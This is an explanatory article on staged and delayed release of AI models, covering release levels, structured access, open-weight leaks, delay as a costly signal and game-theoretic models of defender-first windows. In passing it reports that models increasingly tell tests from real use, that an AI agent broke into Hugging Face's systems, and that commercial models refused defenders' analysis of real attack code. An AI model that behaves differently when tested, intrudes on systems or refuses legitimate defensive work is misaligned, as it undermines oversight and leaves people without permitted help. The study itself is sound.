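# Staged release and deployment delays as an AI safety practice

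## What staged release and delayed release mean

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system available in steps, with time between them to look for problems. Delayed release means holding a finished system back from the public for a time. Both became public issues in 2019, when the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and released smaller versions first. Developers have since pointed to pauses, restricted previews and cancelled launches as evidence that they take safety seriously. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of pause, which the usual terms don't make clear.

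To train a large AI model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second in which developers alternate between refining the model and testing it. The developer then adds an interface, filters and other tools to make a system that people can use. Deployment means putting that system to use, even if only the company's own staff use it, so a model "held back" from the public may still be in heavy use inside the company that built it. Outsiders know particularly little about this internal use, according to the report.

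### Five practices under two names

Staged release originally meant releasing smaller versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The developer watches how people use these weaker versions before releasing the full model.

A developer can instead give the full model to a few users and widen the group later. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, describes a typical sequence for a commercial model: use inside the company, testing by trusted outsiders, trials that compare versions on different users, availability in some products and countries, and then general availability. Seven developers disclosed their stages. Much of that sequence is ordinary product management that a company might follow even for harmless software.

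Developers can also offer hosted access before releasing open weights. With hosted access, people use the model on the developer's servers, either through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in this order. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) explains that a test period lets developers see how people use a model, spot new kinds of misuse and patch the model before releasing the files.

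The developer can also limit a finished model to staff and invited testers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for about six months. It can instead cancel the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

Treating staged release, delayed release and cancellation as the same practice causes confusion. A hosted preview shows developers how the public uses a model, which they cannot learn if they cancel it. Releasing a small model first may reveal little about a danger that only the large one poses.

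### Solaiman's scale

The standard classification of release options comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, drawing on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
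| Gradual or staged | More as time passes | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Send inputs and see outputs through the developer's interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights on their own machines, perhaps without the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Inspect and reuse everything, training data included | BLOOM |

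A more open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control the risks. The developer keeps more control with a more closed release, which also gives it a good deal of power over who benefits.

Staged release doesn't fit neatly on this scale because the other levels are positions, while staging is a movement between positions or sometimes within one. Solaiman placed each system by its original release method, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can now download it. Developers also choose separately between public access and gated access, in which they pick who gets in, and they can gate a website, an API or a download. A single scale from closed to open cannot show all of this. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) instead considers the openness of each component, since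 a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data private, or open a model but keep the surrounding product's safeguards private.

Solaiman found no standard length for a stage. She wrote that serious research into a system's technical and social effects generally takes multiple weeks, and sometimes months or years. A stage lasting a few days can expose an obvious fault, but by this rough measure it is too short for such research.

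### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that an AI model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Under structured access, a developer lets people use the tool but keeps the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

For this, the developer needs both use controls and modification and reproduction controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. They can be software, such as an output filter, or procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards or building a copy without them. Without these, the use controls offer little protection. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. The company sorted proposed applications into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, such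 as spam, and those it would judge case by case. It could also monitor use and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

The alternative is to publish some of the information and withhold the rest. Shevlane argued that this works badly for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of know-how is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, while the rest could not use it at all. Shevlane also classed GPT-2's release as selective disclosure. OpenAI's smaller versions were less capable at everything, so limiting size was a crude way to hold back harmful uses in particular, and people could modify the versions they had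 downloaded.

The obvious objection to structured access is that it lets a company decide who may use a powerful technology when the same company has a commercial interest in selling it. Shevlane answered first that open release lets each user do as they like but gives them no say over what everybody else does, and second that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules instead of developers. The first answer is sound but limited. The second relies on an arrangement that somebody would still have to build. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still treats both Solaiman's levels and structured access as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer access tiers.

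Who decides whether to release a model matters because the decision is only partly technical. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that the hardest step in safety engineering for general-purpose models combines technical with moral judgement, and they argue that neither the engineers nor their managers should settle the moral part alone.

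### Why open weights cannot come back

A developer that hosts a model can still close accounts, tighten filters, remove features or switch the model off after release. Solaiman recounts that Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days after users pointed out risks such as disinformation.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models spread "quickly and irreversibly" and generally escape central monitoring, and users can disable any safety tool that runs alongside the model. People have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards.

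Stable Diffusion showed how easily a developer can lose control of a release timetable. Stability AI reported in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and it offered the weights to approved researchers. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* described the restriction to academics as a precaution against misuse. The early licence forbade recipients to pass the weights on without consent. Rombach and Esser (2022) later replaced it with an open licence in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*.

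The weights leaked anyway, 12 days after the hosted release by Solaiman's count. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August 2022 and records that 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model. The official public release came five days later, on 22 August, as Willison (2022) noted at the time in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Kirn (2022), in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, covered the opening to researchers on 10 August. Twelve days after that is the date of the official release, so Solaiman's count fits the database's date only if the hosted stage began before the opening to researchers.

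The gated download is a likelier cause of the leak than hosted access, which people often blame, because researchers already had the files and only a licence barred them from posting them online. Solaiman warns in general terms that gating is unreliable for downloads, since researchers share things within their circles. If everyone had used the model on Stability's servers during that stage, nobody would have been given the weights, though someone could still have stolen them from the servers. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022). He also pointed to a filter in the software package that was meant to block offensive images, though users could turn it off.

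Hosted access can also leak a model's capabilities, though more slowly. Users can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation. Bengio and colleagues note that this can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models. The imitation keeps working after the developer switches off the original. But distillation takes some work, and the developer can look for suspicious patterns of use while the copying goes on.

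### How the term lost its meaning

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 and only in May recast its position as a "staged release", by which it meant publishing steadily larger versions until the full one was out. This narrow meaning was easy to check, because there were four sizes and anyone could see which had been released. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the version already published could change the plan to release the full model.

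"Staged release" now has a much broader meaning, and a company could use the term for any one of several practices. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an interviewee uses the idea to describe growing openness, from research papers to an API to the weights. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safety measure. Its examples are limiting API access to vetted users, expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in, and keeping the weights off the internet at first.

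"Staged release" no longer has a precise definition for models that the public can use only through a developer's servers. It roughly means that the developer limits access at first and uses the time to find and fix problems. The developer decides how limited access is, how long the limits last, and what findings would stop the next step. Calling a release "staged" is therefore much less informative in 2026 than it was in 2019.

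### Three claims about delay

Developers and their critics make three claims about these practices, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Developers claim that a delay shows safety work, but people disagreed about this from the start. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was smart, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Outsiders can't tell which it is from the delay alone. A delay may also have a cause other than the developer's own caution. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a report in The Verge that OpenAI would limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers because the Trump administration had asked it to.

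Better evidence would show what the developer did with the time. In red-teaming, for instance, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer finds the faults early. A system card is the document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out in advance which risks a company tests for and which results call for more protection or no release. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. This evidence still comes mostly from the developer itself.

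Developers also claim that they learn things from deployment that they cannot learn in the laboratory. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. The policy addresses a real problem, since Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably reflect how systems perform in real use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. But a developer can easily claim to have learned something without saying what. Stability AI, for example, announced that its test users' output had given it "numerous insights" but did not name any in the announcement, promising to share its lessons in the following weeks.

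The third claim comes from critics, who say that safety statements leave out important harms, above all those involving copyright, bias and the environment. An omission can have an innocent explanation. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered these subjects and privacy, but the 2026 edition dropped them. Bengio and colleagues state that they narrowed the report to risks that arise with the most capable systems so that it would complement other assessments. A company can justify a similar omission in its release documents only if another of its documents covers the missing harms. Even if none does, it is a separate question whether a longer wait before release could have reduced those harms.

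## When a delay is evidence of safety work

A developer that waits six months after finishing a model has had time to test and fix it, but may have used the time for something else. The delay is evidence of safety work only to the extent that developers are more likely to wait when they are doing such work than when they aren't.

### Other reasons to wait

A developer may delay a model because it lacks the chips to run it for millions of users, because the product around the model is unfinished, or because its lawyers want more time to assess a lawsuit or the rules of a new market. Companies have little reason to advertise these problems, and it sounds better to say they delayed out of caution.

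Sometimes a government asks for the delay, as the Trump administration did with GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the federal government vetted the organisations that would get the models first, and that OpenAI did not think this process should become the long-term default. The officials may well have had safety in mind, but the restriction is then evidence of their concern and little evidence of OpenAI's. Government policy can also change quickly. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises Washington's reversals over that model as confusing to markets. When officials control access, the length of a restricted stage may depend more on their decisions than on any test result.

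Publicity is another possible motive for a delay, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Critics said this about GPT-2 in 2019, and some have made a broader charge against Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

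Finally, a company may wait for a competitor to release first so that it can see how customers and regulators react before it takes the same risk. It may also not want to start a race, which is a safety motive of a kind but requires no work on the model.

These causes can overlap. A company waiting for chips may run useful safety tests in the meantime, even though safety work did not cause the delay.

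### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a delay should change an outsider's mind. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider is 50% confident that a developer did serious safety work on a model, and that the developer would delay the release with probability 0.8 if it had done this work and 0.5, for one of the other reasons, if it hadn't. Among 100 developers of each kind, 80 that did the work and 50 that didn't would delay. Developers that did the work would account for 80 of the 130 delays, so a delay should raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to about 62%.

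Next, the developer publishes a test the model failed, a description of what it changed, and the result of a retest. Suppose careful developers publish this with probability 0.5 and careless ones with probability 0.05. On average, 40 of the 80 careful developers that delayed would publish, along with 2.5 of the 50 careless ones. Confidence that the developer is careful rises to 40 out of 42.5, or about 94%.

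The same calculation is shorter in odds. The outsider starts at 1 to 1. The delay multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the published tests raise them much more, by a factor of 0.5/0.05 = 10, to 16 to 1.

If the developer delays and then publishes nothing, confidence falls to about 46%, slightly below where it started, so on these numbers such a delay is not evidence of safety work.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group, so that careless developers that delay are as likely to publish a failed test and a fix as careless developers that don't, and likewise for careful ones. This could easily be false, because a company that delays for publicity might also publish a minor fault and a simple repair to make the delay look better. If careless developers that delay publish such material with probability 0.25 instead of 0.05, the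 final figure is about 76%.

Careful developers may also have reasons to keep quiet, so the example doesn't assume that they always publish. The more often they stay silent, the less an outsider can conclude from silence. After Anthropic disclosed troubling behaviour by its model Claude Opus 4, Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might become less forthcoming to avoid a similar backlash. Some were already publishing late or not at all. Google published its document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model.

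### Delay as a costly signal

Delaying a release costs money, and some researchers argue that this makes a delay more credible than a promise. The idea comes from economics. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a paper on hiring and investment, draws on Michael Spence's 1973 work to explain that employers can learn from a candidate's credentials because some people can earn them more easily than others.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this reasoning to AI in October 2023, in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a research group at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on its word, and distinguishes four mechanisms:

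- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for example to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are part of the price from the start, as with a large investment in test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing checks on a system.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is an example.

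In the worked example, a high cost lowers the probability that a careless developer would delay. If that probability were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the delay alone would raise confidence from 50% to about 89%. But the cost has to deter careless developers in particular. A company with an unfinished product loses little by waiting, even if a rival with a finished product would lose a lot.

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, while Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022. The CSET report judged Anthropic's delay the more successful signal. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the report's reasoning that, by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. The report counted the lost revenue as an installment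 cost, which Anthropic could not expect to offset later.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023) quotes The New York Times on an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. He called the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended it as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of AI developers. Altman's reported complaint was about the damage to OpenAI and did not address whether the paper was right about Claude, so it has little bearing on the value of the delay as evidence. Toner's seat on OpenAI's board is a reason to check her comparison of the two companies, though OpenAI came off worse in it.

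### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it began deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. This explanation appears in a passage about not wanting to speed up progress in AI capabilities and mentions no failed test or repair.

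Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since put more weight on doubts about the model itself. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that Amodei worried about the consequences of a release and chose to continue internal safety testing, and that he also wanted to avoid triggering a race. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the company delayed Claude by roughly six months because "we weren't sure of the safety properties" and because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race".

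In all these accounts, Anthropic wanted to avoid a race. The timing fits, since it released Claude after ChatGPT had started one. The 2022 delay is therefore fairly good evidence of restraint, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic found and fixed a problem with Claude. Anthropic published a good deal of safety research, which is better evidence of safety work than the delay is, but its 2023 account doesn't connect any particular finding to the decision to withhold Claude or the decision to release it.

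Even the basic facts are a little uncertain. Anthropic dates Claude's training to spring 2022, while Perrigo dates it to that summer. If Anthropic is right, at least nine months passed before the March 2023 release, rather more than the six Amodei gave, although some of that time may have been spent turning a trained model into a product. It is also unclear whether Anthropic waited until the public could use an equally capable model. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* pointed out that a "smaller" gap suggests Claude was still somewhat ahead of anything publicly available.

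### How much did waiting cost?

Perrigo estimates the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei has called it "very commercially expensive", according to NDTV, and thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI because of it. He said the world probably gained a few months in return.

Those are judgements in hindsight. What a signal reveals about intentions depends on what the sender expected to lose when it made the choice, and in the summer of 2022 nobody, including OpenAI, knew what a chatbot would be worth. In remarks quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, Altman said that the company regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release and did not expect what followed. The model behind it had by then been available for about eight months. But Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring his startup of about 50 people fame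 and fortune. Anthropic probably expected to lose something substantial, but far less than billions. The size of the loss became clear only after ChatGPT was out and the race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid had begun.

The delay may also have helped Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo reports that it made Amodei more credible than other executives to many people concerned with AI safety, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, described the company's essential bet as showing that "a safer technology makes more money". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* later credited the emphasis on safety with helping the company, by then valued at $183 billion, to win large business customers. If the delay contributed to that, it belongs among CSET's reducible costs, because Anthropic earned back at least part of the money.

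This doesn't prove that Anthropic delayed Claude to improve its image. A company that wanted publicity would probably have announced the delay at the time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic published its explanation when it was already deploying the model. The objection is stronger against later delays, because once companies have seen that holding a model back can win trust and customers, even a careless company has more reason to delay.

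A signal can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two problems. The first is "type shift": in standard models of signalling, a sender's intentions stay fixed, but in practice leaders are replaced and people change their aims. The second is "power shift", in which a sacrifice that looks large today becomes trivial compared with what the sender could later gain by breaking its word. The paper is about states, but both problems apply to companies. In 2022 Anthropic was a small startup with no product on the market, so its choice then is weak evidence of what it will do now that it has large investors and many customers. According to the AI Now Institute's page, Anthropic has since amended a core safety principle as competition grew.

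Toner herself came to doubt that good intentions would last. She and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, concluded in an article that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

### What an outsider would need to see

A delay is much stronger evidence of safety work when the developer shows what happened during it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a similar standard for system cards, in which an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the measures taken and the remaining risk. For a delay, an outsider would need to see five things.

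- The test result that caused the delay, and the limit that the model exceeded. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. A developer that chooses its limit after seeing the result can choose one that suits it.
- What the developer changed, whether in the model, in its safeguards or in the rules on who could use it.
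- A retest of the version that the developer actually released, including any problems that remained.
- Who could have said no, and whether they knew enough to do so. OpenAI's board had formal control of the company, yet Toner says that its members learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Altman has replied that they had often discussed a release plan.
- Whether internal use continued. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude while the public waited, so the delay did nothing to limit any risk from use inside the company.

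## Mathematical models of release timing

Delaying the release of an AI model may not prevent any harm. Defenders may not use the time to patch their software, attackers may find another AI model that does the same job, and some faults may stay hidden until the public starts using the model. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of these possibilities. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the results can't show whether a real delay worked, but they do show what must be true for a delay to help.

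### A head start for defenders

An AI model that finds security flaws helps both people who patch software and people who attack it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat the release of such a model as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first, and can release the model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over 48 weekly rounds.

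Each side can try one step on one flaw per round. The attacker has to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users still have to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues assume it takes nine weeks to reach everyone, based on an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. Shipping a patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

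An attack does one unit of damage a week if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more people install it. The defender's welfare is the total damage with a minus sign, less a small cost for each action. The laboratory wants to maximise:

defender's welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

The AI models enter the game as the chance that an attempt at each step succeeds in a given week. These are the rates for Claude Mythos Preview and for its predecessor in the game, Claude Opus 4.6:

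| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview and there is only one flaw, the attacker is ready after about 7 weeks on average and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 12 weeks, so on average the patch comes first.

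Giving an attacker and a defender the same better model helps neither much. When Landolt and colleagues upgraded both sides from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, from -13.79 to -13.22. The defender patches sooner with the better model, but the attacker also attacks sooner, and users install patches no faster than before. Because the attacker gains what the defender loses in an attack, the attacker's payoff barely changes either.

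The paper attributes the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but the lead also depends on the estimated rates. With the GPT-4o rates, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks, before the attacker was ready at about 39. The attacker gets ahead only with the later models, for which the estimated chance of building an exploit rises faster than any other rate.

A gap between the two sides' models makes much more difference. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has the older model, the defender's welfare improves from -13.22 to -9.47 and the attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26. With two flaws, the best window for the laboratory is 24 rounds, or 168 days. This window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units compared with immediate release, which is most of the possible gain from the gap.

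### How far to trust the 168 days

The success rates are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read the same benchmark results and system cards and estimated how often each AI model would complete a step in a week.

The five personas run on one language model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. The researchers checked their results by varying the rates to reflect the disagreement among the personas, and early access for defenders came out best in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on which pair of models they compared. This check can't detect an error that all five personas made. Whether early access helps depends little on the panel, since a weaker attacker can hardly be bad for the defender. But the panel does affect how large the estimated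 benefit is, and the laboratory has to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of waiting.

The length of the window is even less certain. It halves to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two, and Landolt and colleagues never modelled more than three because the calculation grows too quickly. Real software has far more flaws, and real defenders can work on many at once. The researchers also chose the cost of delay. They tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 units a week, at which a window of intermediate length is best in a simplified version of the game. A higher cost makes the best window shorter. They say the calculation identifies a beneficial strategy "rather than a precise duration", so it would be a mistake to judge Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview by whether it lasted 168 days.

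The game also generously assumes that the laboratory cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does, and that the attacker cannot get a better model until the window closes.

### Attackers with substitutes

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get the same capability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies with this in mind. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal the weights, imitate the model through distillation, buy access through an intermediary or download a comparable foreign model. The substitute only has to match the withheld model at the task the attacker wants done.

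Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining a substitute. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95, for an average wait of just over a year, and ordinary defenders have a rate of 0.70, for an average of about 17 months. The rates for independent routes to a substitute add up, so an attacker with several slow routes may still get one fairly soon.

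After a year of restriction at these rates, attackers would have a substitute with probability 0.61 and defenders with probability 0.50. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it then would add more to the defenders' expected capability, because they are more likely to still lack a substitute. In general, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. But in one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

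The third group, opportunists, would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one. They have almost no substitutes, so restriction delays them most. This is a good reason to restrict some models even when a hostile state already has an equivalent. A developer who says a delay "buys time" should therefore specify which attackers it would delay.

There is little real-world evidence about substitutes. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in 2025. But these figures compare release dates, and a model may be available long before a given attacker or defender can use it. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running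 them on at least 64 specialised chips, which a government can afford more easily than a small hospital.

Defenders can also have access to a model but be unable to use it for defensive work. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems that same month, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

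### The chance of protecting software in time

Early access helps defenders only if they finish deploying protection before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. Commey derives the probability that they do:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

- μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, per year, so that they take 1/μ years on average.
- λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, per year.
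- τ is the length of the window in years.
- e is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

The first part, μ/(μ + λ), is the probability that the defenders would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The second part is the probability that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In the paper's slow case, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection (μ = 0.5), while attackers need three months to find a substitute (λ = 4). A one-year window works with probability 0.11. Extending it hardly helps, since even an unlimited window would work with probability 1/9, which is also about 0.11.

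In the baseline case, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95). The formula gives a probability of 0.42 for a three-month window and 0.70 for a one-year window. Waiting longer than a year adds little, because the probability can't exceed 0.72. A window of 168 days, the figure from Landolt and colleagues, would give about 0.58.

| Case | Window | Probability of protection in time |
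|---|---|---|
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 1 year | 0.11 |
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | No limit | 0.11 |
| Baseline | 3 months | 0.42 |
| Baseline | 168 days | 0.58 |
| Baseline | 1 year | 0.70 |
| Baseline | No limit | 0.72 |

The announced length of a window is weak evidence of how much protection it gives. A developer could strengthen the case for its window by reporting how quickly the recipients shipped patches and how much of the exposed software they covered. Coverage matters separately because the formula describes a single representative deployment, so it doesn't account for cases where, for example, ten companies might patch their own systems in time but leave everyone else exposed.

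The assumption of constant rates is convenient but may be badly wrong, because it makes an attacker as likely to obtain a substitute in the first week as in any later week. If attackers mainly have to wait for someone to publish a comparable open-weight model, the early weeks may be fairly safe. If no substitute could arrive for six months, defenders working at the baseline speed would have a 0.68 chance of finishing within 168 days, compared with 0.58 under the constant rate. A theft on the first day would have the opposite effect. The formula also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders.

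### Which release policy comes out best

Protecting software in time is only one part of Commey's comparison, which also counts the benefits of wider use, misuse by opportunists and losses that nobody can reverse once the weights are public. It covers four policies:

- controlled access through the developer's servers or to approved users;
- a defender-first window followed by public release of the weights with safeguards;
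- immediate release of open weights with safeguards;
- immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions.

Commey gives even removable safeguards some value because they discourage casual misuse, and subtracts something for the trouble they cause legitimate users.

At the baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, because the calculation capped windows at two years and the result was close to the cap.

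Commey then varied 13 of the inputs together and found the best policy at each of 2,048 combinations. The exercise was repeated with wider ranges for the inputs:

| Policy | Share of wins, reference ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

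With narrower ranges, controlled access won at only 7.7% of the points and minimally restricted weights at 0.5%. An analyst can therefore make controlled access look four times as promising by widening the ranges, without any new evidence. The percentages measure how often a policy won across the points, not the probability that it is right, and the 43.6% does not support open release. Many of the wins were also close. In the reference ranges, the defender-first window won at 642 points, but its lead was negligible at 118 of them.

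Controlled access won more often when opportunistic misuse was higher, at 38.2% of the points in the highest quarter of the range and 2.5% in the lowest. It also won more often when attackers found substitutes slowly, at 25.3% of the points in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. The assumed benefits of wider access affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution did. Whether to withhold a model can therefore depend on how much good it would do, even if the debate is mainly about attackers.

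Commey also notes that a laboratory may profit from restricting a model, since hosted access brings in subscriptions and usage data even if the restriction protects nobody. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, delay can only lose the laboratory money. If restriction can be profitable, a laboratory might keep a model on its own servers for longer than the public interest requires. It might also release weights too early in order to undercut a competitor.

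### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Giving defenders a head start matters for known dangers. A delay may also be worthwhile because nobody yet knows how harmful a technology is, but economists disagree about whether this uncertainty is a reason to go slower or faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slower adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable it has become. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so society should start with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest and add others as it grows more confident.

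In their numerical example, the initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly when the damage would exceed what the technology produces, because it makes a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits to come. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

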